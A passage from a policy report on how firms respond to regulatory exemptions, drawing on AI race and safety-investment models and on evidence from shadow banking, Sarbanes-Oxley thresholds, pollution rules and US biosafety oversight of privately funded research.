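The result depends on how the specialist responds when the generalist invests less in safety. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated specialist adds the same amount of safety regardless of what the generalist has done, so cuts by the generalist would make the final product less safe and reduce the generalist's revenue. A floor on the specialist removes that deterrent. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider supplying several competing firms, which bear the cost of accidents and invest in safety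 until further investment is no longer profitable. These firms fill any gap the provider leaves, with or without a rule, so a weak floor gives the provider no new reason to cut safety. Tsoy found that a floor on the downstream firms never reduces investment in safety, though a very strict one might lead them to abandon the AI model.

Tsoy's assumption seems more realistic for ordinary mistakes, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, because the agency suffers if customers complain. But a specialist often can't repair a flaw deep inside the generalist's model, so the generalist's effort matters more in those cases than it does in either paper.

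### Races in which some developers stay free

Pollution models leave out the advantage of being first. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three AI labs that each decide how much computing power to devote to making their models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Gan took the main inputs from a published scenario, so the results illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. In the baseline, racing labs get through the dangerous period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the best pace for the labs as a group, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%.

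Restraining one lab achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab. Its rivals become more likely to win, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe but also makes each month of head start worth more. They slow down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps, and speed up if the prize is comparatively small. In the baseline, these two effects cancel out when the restriction is small, and the rivals slow only part of the way when it is larger. In this model, a partial rule therefore doesn't necessarily push the unrestrained labs to take more risk.

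A rule can also bind every lab but leave some of what they do unregulated. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on the speed of development. Gan simulated a rule that required every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety, up from 5%. The simulated labs responded by raising the share they used for capabilities from 50% to 75%, which they took from customer services. The risk of catastrophe still fell from 75% to about 54%, but it would have fallen further if the race had not sped up.

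Which labs a rule leaves free may matter a good deal. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing firms, and in one possible outcome the leader pauses to let safety research catch up while the firm behind always races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) similarly found that participants who were behind in a simplified race game were more likely to choose unsafe development. Laws that exempt small developers often exempt the ones that are behind. This is some reason to expect *r*ᵤ to be higher than *r*₀, although a game is weak evidence about companies, and a lagging developer's models may be less capable of doing harm.

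Earlier race models suggest that some exemptions are harmless. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers pay an extra cost and move at speed 1, while unsafe ones move at a higher speed *s* but risk a disaster that wipes out their own gains. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same approach and finds that a short race needs regulation only if the probability of disaster is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe work is twice as fast, the range is 50% to about 83%. Below the range, speed is worth the risk even for the group, and above it, developers choose safety out of self-interest. These results assume that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. When others share the damage, as in Gan's model, a developer's self-interest is a much poorer guide to what is best for the group.

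### Why firms may leave an exemption unused

Firms give up more to qualify for some exemptions than for others, and a leading developer probably loses the most by using the exemption for open-source models. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) treated openness as a scale from 0 to 1. A developer pays a fixed regulatory cost if its model falls below a legal threshold on that scale. A developer whose model is above the threshold avoids that cost but gives up much of the revenue from charging for access.

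The revenue a developer gives up by opening its model grows with the model's quality, while the regulatory cost does not. The exemption therefore attracts developers of weaker models first, and a regulator would need a much larger penalty to make the developer of a very strong model open it. A developer could choose to be exactly as open as the exemption requires, so a cluster of releases just above that threshold would be a sign that the exemption was affecting developers' decisions.

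Migration can be expensive if customers require compliance, even for a company that would save the full €400,000 in compliance costs mentioned earlier. With annual sales of €20 million and a 50% profit margin, the company would lose that much profit in a year if 4% of its sales depended on compliance. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), which models users, developers and regulators, finds that discerning users are vital to effective regulation. Hospitals and banks can be discerning because they have staff to check a supplier's certificates. Someone downloading a free model usually can't check them, and may not care.

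A firm in the exempt channel also remains liable, unless the exemption covers lawsuits. In Tsoy's model, higher fines for accidents lead to more investment in safety. The provider has a reason to invest even if it isn't liable, because its customers will pay more for an AI model that causes fewer accidents. Reputation can also encourage this investment, but Qiu and colleagues count it as a benefit of openness, so it could also draw developers towards an exemption. These incentives are weakest for the worst outcomes, because no court can collect more than a company owns. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks.

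A company that sells in both covered and exempt markets may find it cheaper to make one product for both. A separate exempt version is worthwhile only if the total saving on exempt sales exceeds the fixed cost of developing and supporting that version. If a rule requires expensive tests before a model's release, a developer that has already paid for them gains little by selling an untested version elsewhere. But if the rule requires a safeguard that slows the product down or annoys users, the developer may be able to switch it off for exempt customers at almost no cost.

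## Statistical studies of exemptions in finance, company law and pollution control

Only records of what firms did can show how many use an exemption, and the best records come from lending, company accounts, employment and air pollution. Thousands of firms in these fields have operated under rules with exemptions for decades, and economists can compare firms on either side of a threshold or places with and without a rule. Some rules moved a lot of activity, others moved almost none, and one set of banking rules had both effects.

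### Mortgages outside the banks

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Lenders that take no deposits are exempt from this requirement and from much other supervision. Economists call them shadow banks, though many are ordinary mortgage companies. Their share of new American home loans rose from roughly 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015, while regulators tightened the rules for banks. Their share of loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which go to less creditworthy borrowers, rose from 45% to 75%.

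Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, tried to estimate how much of this growth the rules caused. They studied four changes that burdened some banks more than others: higher capital requirements, harsher treatment of the right to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over past lending, and the closure of one bank regulator, which put its banks under another. Each change affected some counties more than others, depending on which banks operated there. Banks retreated most from the counties where their burden was heaviest, and shadow banks partly filled the gap.

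Shadow banks' share rose by 6.5 percentage points more in a county with average exposure to the lawsuits than in a county with none, according to slides by Buchak and colleagues. A second estimate in the same slides, which adjusts for the share of big banks in each county, implies a difference of only about 2.3 points. Much of the first figure may therefore reflect something about big banks other than the lawsuits.

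Buchak and colleagues built a model of the mortgage market to explain the national trend. In the model, regulation accounts for roughly 60% of the shadow banks' growth, and technology, mainly online applications, accounts for roughly 30%. In their 2017 draft, the shares were 55% and 35%.

The main weakness is that the total burden of regulation cannot be observed directly, so the model estimates it from interest rates and market shares. Banks lost customers despite having slightly cheaper funding and a better product, and the model attributes this to an increase in the regulatory burden. The 60% attributed to regulation could therefore include the effects of anything else that held banks back.

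Falling interest rates may also explain some of the growth of shadow banks. Deposits give banks cheap funding, but this advantage shrinks as rates fall. Sarto and Wang (2023), in *The Secular Decline in Interest Rates and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, estimated how much each bank stood to lose from falling rates, based on its past mix of loans and deposits. For each additional percentage point of exposure among a county's banks, the shadow banks' share grew by around 10% more. Sarto and Wang see this as adding to the regulatory explanation. The two causes also interact. Banks build up capital mostly from profits, so losing profit does more damage when capital rules are strict.

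Buchak and colleagues report in their slides that shadow bank loans were only 0.02–0.04% more likely to default, so the loans that moved were not obviously much worse. The greater concern is that government guarantees backed many of these loans, so taxpayers carried risks taken by lightly supervised lenders.

### Corporate loans

Large companies often borrow from a group of lenders that each hold a share of the loan. A bank that is short of capital can sell its share to a hedge fund or another investor that the capital rules don't cover. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) uses a confidential register kept by American regulators to track such sales from 1993 to 2014.

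They compared banks that held shares of the same loan in the same year, so the quality of the loan couldn't explain why one bank sold and another didn't. Banks with less capital sold more. When the average capital ratio of a loan's banks was one standard deviation (2.1 percentage points) lower, nonbanks held 3.25 percentage points more of the loan, compared with an average share of 23.1%.

Banks with little capital may also differ in other ways, such as how well they are run. To account for this, Irani and colleagues used unexpected changes in the version of Basel III, an international agreement on bank capital, that American regulators proposed in June 2012. The changes mostly concerned real estate, so they left some banks with larger capital shortfalls than others for reasons unrelated to their corporate lending. Each additional percentage point of shortfall raised the chance that a bank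 sold its share of a given loan in the next quarter by about 0.4 percentage points, from an average of 2.5%. Nonbanks' share also grew more in loans whose banks had larger shortfalls.

This looks like migration rather than relabelling, because banks short of capital sold their loans to outsiders. They could have passed the loans to nonbank companies in their own corporate group, where regulators might still have examined them, but they hardly did so.

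Irani and colleagues also found signs of harm in the 2008 financial crisis. Borrowers whose loans had more nonbank funding lost more of their credit, and the market price of those loans fell further. The effects were worse where the nonbanks could quickly lose their own funding, as hedge funds can. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because nonbanks may have bought loans that would have done worse in a crisis whoever held them. Irani and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether shadow banks made the economy worse off overall.

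A rule can also push the riskiest business in particular out of regulated firms. In *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks*, Seru (2019) describes guidance from 2013 that kept large American banks out of the riskiest loans to heavily indebted companies. Nonbanks then stepped in to make those loans.

### Firms that stay small

A firm can also become or remain exempt by not growing. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law, requires managers of listed companies to assess their internal financial controls and an outside auditor to check the assessment. Between 2003 and 2008 the Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed these requirements for companies whose public float (the market value of the shares that insiders don't hold) was below $75 million. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and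 Zimmerman, 2009) found that some companies deliberately stayed below that threshold.

In their 2008 draft, Gao and colleagues compared exempt companies with covered ones worth up to $150 million, before the Act (1999–2001) and after the first postponement (2003–2005). Relative to the covered companies, exempt ones became 8.5 percentage points more likely to be below the line a year later. Across the whole sample, 77% of companies were below it.

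Exempt companies with a float of at least $45 million cut their investment by 3.3% of total assets relative to smaller exempt companies, and they were more likely to pay out cash to shareholders. Regulators measured the float only on the last day of a company's second financial quarter. Exempt companies released more bad news and reported lower earnings in that quarter, which suggests that some were trying to make themselves look less valuable.

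The covered companies are an imperfect comparison group because they were larger. The earlier period also included the end of the dot-com boom, which may have affected small and larger companies differently. Gao and colleagues could not tell whether managers were saving shareholders money or protecting themselves from scrutiny.

Bunching provides a more direct test. Researchers count the companies at each size, fit a smooth curve to the counts away from the threshold, and extend the curve across it. If the curve predicts 100 companies just below the threshold and there are 120, the excess is 20. The excess below $75 million was statistically detectable after 2003, but it was modest and had practically disappeared by 2010.

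The low cost of compliance may explain why the effect was so small. According to RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*, median audit fees in 2004 among companies worth up to $75 million were 1.14% of revenue for those that filed the new reports and 0.79% for those that didn't. Among companies worth more than $1 billion, the figures were 0.13% and 0.07%. The extra cost was a much larger share of revenue for small companies, but even for them it was only about a third of a percent, which is seldom a good reason to stop growing.

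The exemption may have done more harm among companies that never changed their size. In *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that the exemption saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But some exempt companies misreported the state of their controls, and Ge and colleagues estimated one of the resulting costs at $719 million.

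Many French labour rules similarly apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, had no unaffected group of French firms for comparison, so they used a model to estimate how large firms would have been without the threshold. They compared these estimates with firms' actual sizes between 1995 and 2007 and calculated that the rules cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would.

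The cost to the whole economy is much less certain. Their working paper estimates it at below 1% of GDP if wages can adjust freely and above 5% if wages can't fall. The study's main weakness is how much this estimate depends on the model. In both cases, small firms gained and workers lost the most.

### Where new factories open

Since 1978 the US federal government has decided each year which counties fail its air quality standards, and polluting plants in those counties must install specific equipment. Becker and Henderson, in *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries* (2000), used plant records from 1963 to 1992 to compare plant openings in counties that failed the standards with those in counties that met them. Failing the standards reduced the number of new plants in polluting industries by 26–45%.

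This is one of the largest effects in any of these studies, but it overstates how many plants moved, because each move both lowers the count in the dirty counties and raises it in the clean ones. If each group would have had 100 new plants and 15 move from dirty counties to clean ones, the dirty counties get 85 and the clean ones 115, so the dirty counties have 26% fewer. For a gap of 45%, about 29 plants have to move. On these assumptions, between 15% and 29% of the dirty counties' plants moved, not 26–45%. If some plants were never built anywhere, even fewer moved.

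The rules were stricter for large plants, so firms could also avoid them by building small ones. Becker and Henderson found that industries with bigger plants were affected most and that production shifted towards single-plant firms, which were less regulated. Large plants that predated the rules were partly exempt, much as the EU AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market until their design changes. Both the old plants and the new small ones added to pollution.

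The moves between counties may have been less harmful. Becker and Henderson report in their working paper that polluting activity shifted towards cleaner and less populated areas. The same amount of pollution would hurt fewer people there, although it would also dirty air that had been clean.

The most polluting industries seem to respond most. Condliffe and Morgan (2009), in *The Effects Of Air Quality Regulation Enforcement And The Firm Location Decision*, also found that stricter county rules deterred new plants, and that they deterred heavy polluters more than moderate ones. Both studies concern new plants, so they provide little evidence about whether existing factories would move.

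### Where little moved

The banking rules that drove so many mortgages to shadow banks barely affected the market for jumbo loans, which are mortgages too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, to buy. Shadow banks usually sell their loans soon after making them, often to these two companies. A lender that makes a jumbo loan generally has to keep it, which banks can do because they have deposits.

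In *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (2018), Buchak, Matvos and colleagues compared loans below the limit with jumbo loans, which exceed it. From 2008 to 2017, shadow banks gained 30% of the market for loans below the limit, while banks kept around 80% or more of the jumbo market. The banks' share jumps by 30 percentage points exactly at the limit. If banks held more of the jumbo market only because wealthier borrowers preferred them, their share would rise gradually with loan size.

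Sarto and Wang found that in areas where falling interest rates had hurt local banks most, shadow banks grew strongly even in loans that government-backed buyers wouldn't take.

Stricter supervision can also increase the activity it covers. One of the four changes in the mortgage study was the closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision, whose banks passed to a stricter regulator. According to *The death of a regulator*, these banks then increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10%. Tougher supervisors may have made them better at assessing and managing loans. The banks may also have switched from mortgages to business lending, which would fit the findings of both studies.

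The EU's carbon market is the best-known case in which economists looked for migration and didn't find it. Factories in the market need a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit, while foreign competitors don't. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, examined trade flows and found no evidence that the market had shifted emissions abroad. But manufacturers received most of their permits free during the years studied, and most industries' carbon costs were tiny compared with their spending on materials. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a high carbon price would do.

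Economists have also tested more generally whether polluters move to countries with lax rules. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed this work in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* and concluded that environmental rules affect trade and plant location, but that the effects are small and mostly limited to industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. This doesn't contradict the American county studies, because a firm that moves abroad may lose the customers, currency and legal system it would keep by building in the next county.

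### What separates large effects from small ones

Most of the pattern is explained by how easily the activity can move, how much the rule costs compared with the profit at stake, and how well the exempt product can replace the covered one.

| Activity | Ease of moving | Cost of the rule | Exempt substitute | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mortgages | Borrower applies elsewhere | Probably high after 2008 | Nearly identical loan | Large |
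| Jumbo mortgages | Borrower applies elsewhere | Probably high after 2008 | Few exempt lenders can fund one | Small |
| Corporate loans | Bank sells its share | High for banks short of capital | Same loan, new owner | Moderate |
| Listed companies near $75 million | Only by staying small | About 0.35% of revenue in extra audit fees | None needed | Modest and temporary |
| New polluting plants | Free choice before construction | Equipment, with stricter rules for large plants | Same goods from another county | Large |
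| European manufacturing | Needs capacity abroad | Very low | Imports | None found |

The mortgage comparison is the most useful because the banks and the rules were the same for both kinds of loan. The main difference was whether exempt lenders could supply the loan, and when they couldn't, that was enough to prevent most of the migration. The other cases differ in several ways at once, so they can't show which condition matters most.

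A firm gains by staying below a size threshold only if complying with the rule would cost more than the growth it gives up. A French firm that would otherwise have 52 employees loses little by stopping at 49, but one that could grow to 500 would lose most of its potential business. Size thresholds therefore mainly affect firms that are already close to them, unless a rule is so expensive that avoiding it is worth giving up a lot of growth.

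### How far this carries over to AI

Training one of the most advanced models is a bit like making a jumbo loan, because few exempt developers have the chips, money and staff to do it. A rule on the leading developers therefore probably wouldn't shift much of this work to small firms. Adapting an open-weight model is more like making an ordinary mortgage. Many people can do it, and the result may be good enough for the same customer, so this work is more likely to move to exempt developers.

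The cost of compliance also suggests that smaller firms are more affected. The €400,000 estimate for complying with the EU AI Act would be 8% of annual revenue for a start-up with revenue of €5 million, but 0.004% for a developer with €10 billion. This may understate the burden on a leading developer, because if a test delays a release by two months while a competitor goes ahead, the lost sales could be far greater than the cost of the test.

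Data centres, like factories, are hard to move once built. The county studies suggest that a local rule would have most effect when a company is choosing where to build its next one. But a developer can also rent computing power in a distant data centre without moving its staff, whereas a manufacturer using a distant factory has to ship the goods. Counting where data centres open could therefore miss a lot of migration.

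The comparison is weaker in two other respects. First, there are only a handful of leading AI developers, whereas Gao and colleagues had 6,946 yearly observations of companies and the mortgage study covered more than 3,000 counties. A handful is too few for a reliable statistical comparison or for the smooth curve of sizes needed to measure bunching. Averages are also less useful with so few developers. If five developers did equal amounts of covered work and one moved, a fifth of the work would move at once, however weak the average incentive was.

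Second, AI models can be copied, unlike a loan, which leaves a bank's books when it is sold, or a factory, which is built in one county instead of another. A developer can release a model's weights and keep selling the same model through a covered service. Exempt activity then rises without a fall in covered activity, so the leakage rate has no meaningful value. A study that looked only for a decline in covered activity would miss the increase in exempt activity.

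A single release could also outlast the exemption that prompted it, because nobody can recall the copies. The bunching below $75 million, by contrast, faded within a few years.

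## Biological research outside publicly funded oversight

American rules on dangerous biological research contain a large exemption that depends on who pays for the work, whereas the EU AI Act exempts research based on its purpose. The US government attaches most of these rules to its grants, so a laboratory that takes no federal money is largely exempt. Biology is in some ways a closer precedent for AI than mortgages or factories, because relatively few specialists do the riskiest work and one accident could harm people far away. But the records are much worse, and most of the evidence comes from single cases.

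### Rules that come with the money

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, publishes the NIH Guidelines on handling and containing organisms with altered or synthetic genetic material. The current version requires any institution that receives NIH support for this kind of work to comply, "irrespective of the source of funding" for a particular project (NIH, 2024). A university with such support therefore can't avoid the Guidelines by paying for a risky experiment with a private donation, but a company without NIH support has no duty to follow them. The penalties NIH can impose, which are suspending grants or requiring advance approval of projects, also mean little to a laboratory without grants.

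Private laboratories must obey the law on "select agents", a list of pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public, animal or plant health. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, explains that federal laws and regulations govern who may possess, use or transfer these agents. But a private laboratory that works only with unlisted organisms falls outside these rules.

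| Rule | Federally funded project | Private project at a federally funded institution | Laboratory with no federal money |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines | Must comply if NIH pays | Must comply if NIH funds similar work there | Voluntary |
| July 2026 policy on dangerous research | Ban or prior review | Institution must identify and report it | "Strongly encouraged" to set up oversight |
| Select-agent law | Must comply | Must comply | Must comply |

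### From the 2014 pause to the 2026 ban

In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the U.S. government paused new funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Work under federal contracts had to stop, but the government only asked scientists with existing grants to pause, according to its questions and answers on the policy (U.S. government, 2014). It also asked researchers with other sources of funding to pause, according to BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014).

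NIH initially identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. The final number was 21, of which 10 later received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, citing what NIH's director told the New York Times. To grant an exception, the head of the funding agency had to determine in writing that the research was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Either a surprising share of the projects were urgent, or the test was fairly loose.

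The government had planned for the review to take a year, but NIH lifted the pause only after 38 months, in December 2017, according to its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Under the framework that replaced the pause, the health department reviewed the riskiest proposals before an agency funded them and gave the agency a non-binding recommendation. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reports GAO's finding that the department had reviewed only three proposals by early 2023. GAO also found that the department had limited oversight of privately funded work on such pathogens.

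In 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy, which still applied only to federally funded research. It was due to start in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The White House's order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), also gave them 180 days to put into effect a strategy for tracking and restricting dangerous gain-of-function research done without federal money. If they lacked the legal powers to carry it out, they were to draft legislation.

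The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sends borderline proposals to an independent review body. A university that receives federal life-science money must also check its privately funded projects and report any dangerous ones every year, but the policy does not forbid them. The 2025 order may be stricter, because it requires grant recipients to certify that they don't take part in certain dangerous research. Its wording is unclear about whether this covers research in the United States or only research abroad.

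Laboratories without federal funding remain exempt. If they don't set up similar oversight, they may hurt their chances of winning federal grants and contracts later. That could concern a start-up, but it would matter little to a company that never applies for them. In a footnote, officials accept that stopping this research at every US organisation would require a new statute. The strategy for privately funded work was due in early November 2025, but the July 2026 policy still left further measures for a working group to explore.

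The 2026 policy also largely exempts work done only on computers, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The ban and the reviews apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent. The 2014 pause had a similar exemption for computer modelling, although software could do much less then. The White House's science office must now convene a group to monitor how AI is changing biology.

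Nobody in the federal government has complete information on private high-containment laboratories. GAO has repeatedly called for a single body to assess the combined risk from all such laboratories, including privately funded ones, but the government had not acted on this by December 2025. Pathogen research could therefore move into private laboratories without appearing in any official count.

### Screening DNA orders through the buyers

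Many laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, which can check both the order and the customer before shipping. The federal framework for this screening, issued in 2024, places requirements on federally funded buyers and does not directly oblige suppliers to screen anyone. Trump's 2025 order kept that approach. It requires agencies that fund life-science research to ensure that purchases go to suppliers that follow the framework, and it calls for a revised version, also enforced by the threat of lost grants.

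Requiring screening for federally funded purchases may also lead suppliers to screen other orders. A supplier that wants university customers has to screen their orders, and it may find it simpler to screen everyone's than to run two systems. A supplier that sells only to private buyers doesn't have that incentive, and it avoids the cost of screening. The White House evidently saw this gap, because it asked for screening in "non-federally funded settings" as part of the strategy due in November 2025.

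### Stem cells and private money

The best evidence that scientists use exempt funding comes from a rule about ethics rather than safety. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal grants for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body, but only for work on existing cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory). Many scientists wanted new lines, partly because mouse cells had contaminated most of the old ones. They could use private or state money to work on new lines if they kept that work separate from their federally funded research.

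*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the effect of the 2001 policy by counting how many later papers cited 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells each year, separating American authors from the rest. It did the same for 51 early papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. Americans had pioneered both fields in 1998, and the policy didn't affect RNA interference. If American science was simply losing ground to other countries, the US share of citations should have fallen in both fields.

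The US fell behind in stem cell research. In 2002 and 2003, American follow-on work was 59% lower, relative to the rest of the world, than the comparison predicted. The gap averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007 and was no longer statistically detectable in 2007.

Over the whole period, output fell by about 33% at the 25 top-ranked US universities and by 46% at other American institutions. By 2004, the top universities had recovered almost completely, but the others never fully caught up. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001, but there was no lasting effect.

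Furman and colleagues also interviewed researchers, who suggested that the rule mattered less at institutions that could easily raise private money. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million in donor support by 2006. Several of its professors kept separate laboratories for their embryonic stem cell work. This is fairly good evidence that research moved from funding covered by the rule to funding exempt from it, and that the move took around three years even at some of the richest universities in the world.

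State governments later began funding stem cell research themselves, and their money was exempt from the federal limits. California responded to those limits in 2004 by allocating $3 billion to the research over ten years. *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* compares California with a control state built from data on other states and finds that California produced 20% more stem cell publications than the control after the policy. But state money can't explain the start of the national recovery, because no state paid out research grants until New Jersey did in December 2005.

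The 59% figure probably overstates how much research left the country. As with new factories, each move counts twice, because it lowers the American total and raises the foreign one. If each side would otherwise have produced 100 papers, moving about 42 of them abroad would create a 59% gap. Some of the missing American work may also have stopped rather than moved, and countries such as Singapore and Israel were building up their own stem cell research anyway.

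The timing raises another doubt, because American output was already falling behind in 2001, too early for a policy announced that August to have had much effect on published papers. Furman and colleagues accept that the uncertainty after the 2000 election may also have discouraged scientists. When they instead used research on other kinds of stem cells as the comparison, they found a clear fall only in 2002 and 2003. But scientists could easily switch between those fields, so the policy probably affected that comparison group too.

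Dangerous pathogen research is probably less likely than stem cell research to move to private funding. Stem cells offered donors the hope of curing diseases such as diabetes. Few philanthropists would want to pay for an expensive high-containment laboratory to make influenza more transmissible. A drug company might have a commercial reason to do related work, but it would also have to consider what an accident would cost.

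### An experiment taken abroad

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, took an experiment abroad while his university was still reviewing it. In 1979, he applied to the university's human-subjects committee for permission to treat beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, by adding working genes to patients' bone marrow cells. He treated one patient in Israel and another in Italy in July 1980, and the university rejected his application the same month. The treatment doesn't seem to have helped or harmed either patient.

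The delay at UCLA is the obvious explanation for the move, but Cline also had a medical reason to go, since beta-thalassaemia is much more common around the Mediterranean than in California. The hospital in Jerusalem also had oversight, through its own review committee. Cline told the Israelis that he wouldn't use recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, and then used it.

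American officials could still punish Cline. NIH investigated and concluded in 1981 that he had broken both the federal rules on human subjects and the NIH Guidelines. He lost several grants, resigned as head of his division, and faced special scrutiny of his grant applications for three years. A law that applied only on American soil might not have covered the experiments, but NIH could enforce its funding rules because Cline still needed its money when he came home. Those rules would have had little effect on a privately funded scientist.

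### The Reedley laboratory

In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse, and officials then found an unlicensed laboratory inside. When inspectors searched the building in 2023, they found about a thousand mice and many containers of biological material, some labeled as dangerous pathogens. The company behind the laboratory, Prestige BioTech, was connected to a business that sold medical test kits. Federal prosecutors later charged the man who ran it over the kits and false statements to regulators.

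The Reedley laboratory illustrates a gap in oversight. It had no NIH grant that could be withdrawn, and inspectors from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported no evidence of select agents. A House committee later criticised the CDC for declining to test the samples, so that finding offers limited reassurance.

The case is poor evidence of migration, however. The operators had moved from nearby Fresno, where the same federal rules applied, and there is no evidence that they would have sought federal grants under looser rules. They also ignored state and local requirements that did apply to them. Extending the NIH Guidelines to private laboratories would have given one more duty to people already operating without a licence, though a duty to register might have prompted someone to look for them sooner.

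### Did the 2014 pause move research to China?

Some politicians and commentators claim that the 2014 pause drove gain-of-function research to China, particularly to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. According to public records, American money supported coronavirus research at the institute while the pause was in force. The money came from a grant that NIH had awarded in the first half of 2014 to EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, which passed part of it to the institute.

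In 2016, NIH managers asked a committee to decide whether some of the proposed experiments fell under the pause. The committee let them go ahead, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of this research. Critics say NIH read its own definition too narrowly. If they are right, the problem was weak enforcement or relabelling, because NIH kept funding the work as research that the pause did not cover.

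The Wuhan grant is not evidence that the U.S. pause moved research to China, because the grant came months before the pause and China had been planning the high-containment laboratory in Wuhan for about a decade. Evidence of a move would be a project that stopped in the United States, restarted in China, and would have stayed if not for the pause. No public record identifies one. Since the pause affected only about 21 projects, investigators with access to the grant files could probably trace what happened to each of them. Even if the COVID-19 pandemic began in a laboratory, that would not show that the pause had sent the research to Wuhan.

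The 2025 order ends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and in countries without adequate oversight. That stops American taxpayers from supporting the work, but it also ends the conditions attached to the money. Under the current Guidelines, NIH-funded genetic research abroad must follow the host country's rules or, if there are none, get approval from an NIH-approved committee and a national authority. If a foreign laboratory replaces its American grant with local funding and continues the work, NIH loses the limited influence those conditions gave it.

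### Companies that complied anyway

The original NIH Guidelines of 1976 covered recombinant DNA research but did not bind private companies. Many early biotechnology firms still said they followed them, and some asked NIH for permission they did not legally need. Eli Lilly, which was preparing to make human insulin with bacteria that Genentech had engineered, asked NIH to let it exceed the limit of ten litres per culture. By 1980, NIH had a formal procedure for voluntary compliance. The Guidelines still include one, with provisions for approving a company's biosafety committee and protecting its commercial secrets.

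Companies had good reasons to cooperate. In 1977 Congress considered several bills that would have extended the Guidelines to private research, and voluntary compliance helped the industry argue that it didn't need a law. That same year, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the Guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city. A firm hoping to sell a genetically engineered drug would also need approval from the Food and Drug Administration, and could expect awkward questions, and perhaps lawsuits, if it had ignored the accepted safety standard. Following the Guidelines also became cheaper as scientists grew less worried about the risks and NIH repeatedly relaxed the rules.

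Even so, the rules may have influenced how companies worked. Genentech made its insulin gene chemically, which let it avoid the strict containment that the Guidelines required for genes taken from human cells. A rival team from Harvard used human genetic material, and in 1978 it took its experiment to Porton Down, a British laboratory built for germ-warfare research, because the rules required the highest level of containment. The rules' effect on Genentech is less clear, since its collaborators had already made another hormone from a synthetic gene and might have used the same method anyway.

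NIH did not routinely inspect these companies, so the evidence that they complied comes largely from the firms themselves. They had believable motives to comply, though, and the White House's voluntary tests of AI models rely on similar ones. Like Eli Lilly, a leading AI developer has customers to reassure and a reason to head off stricter laws. The people running the Reedley laboratory, by contrast, were trying to avoid officials altogether.

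NIH still has to rely on persuasion outside the institutions it funds. In August 2026 it published a draft replacement for the Guidelines, *Request for Comment* (2026). The draft would cover a wider range of biological hazards and would apply to any institution that receives NIH money, even for unrelated work. For everyone else, NIH asked the public to suggest "strategies for encouraging voluntary compliance".

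## Export controls on encryption and satellites

A laboratory can avoid most American rules on dangerous biology by not taking federal money. Export controls apply regardless of who pays, but in the 1990s and 2000s companies got around them by weakening a product, printing its source code on paper, or trying to build it without American parts. The best-known cases are encryption and commercial satellites. Foreign companies could already make similar products in both fields, and American industry complained that it was losing the market to them because of the rules.

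### Strong and weak encryption

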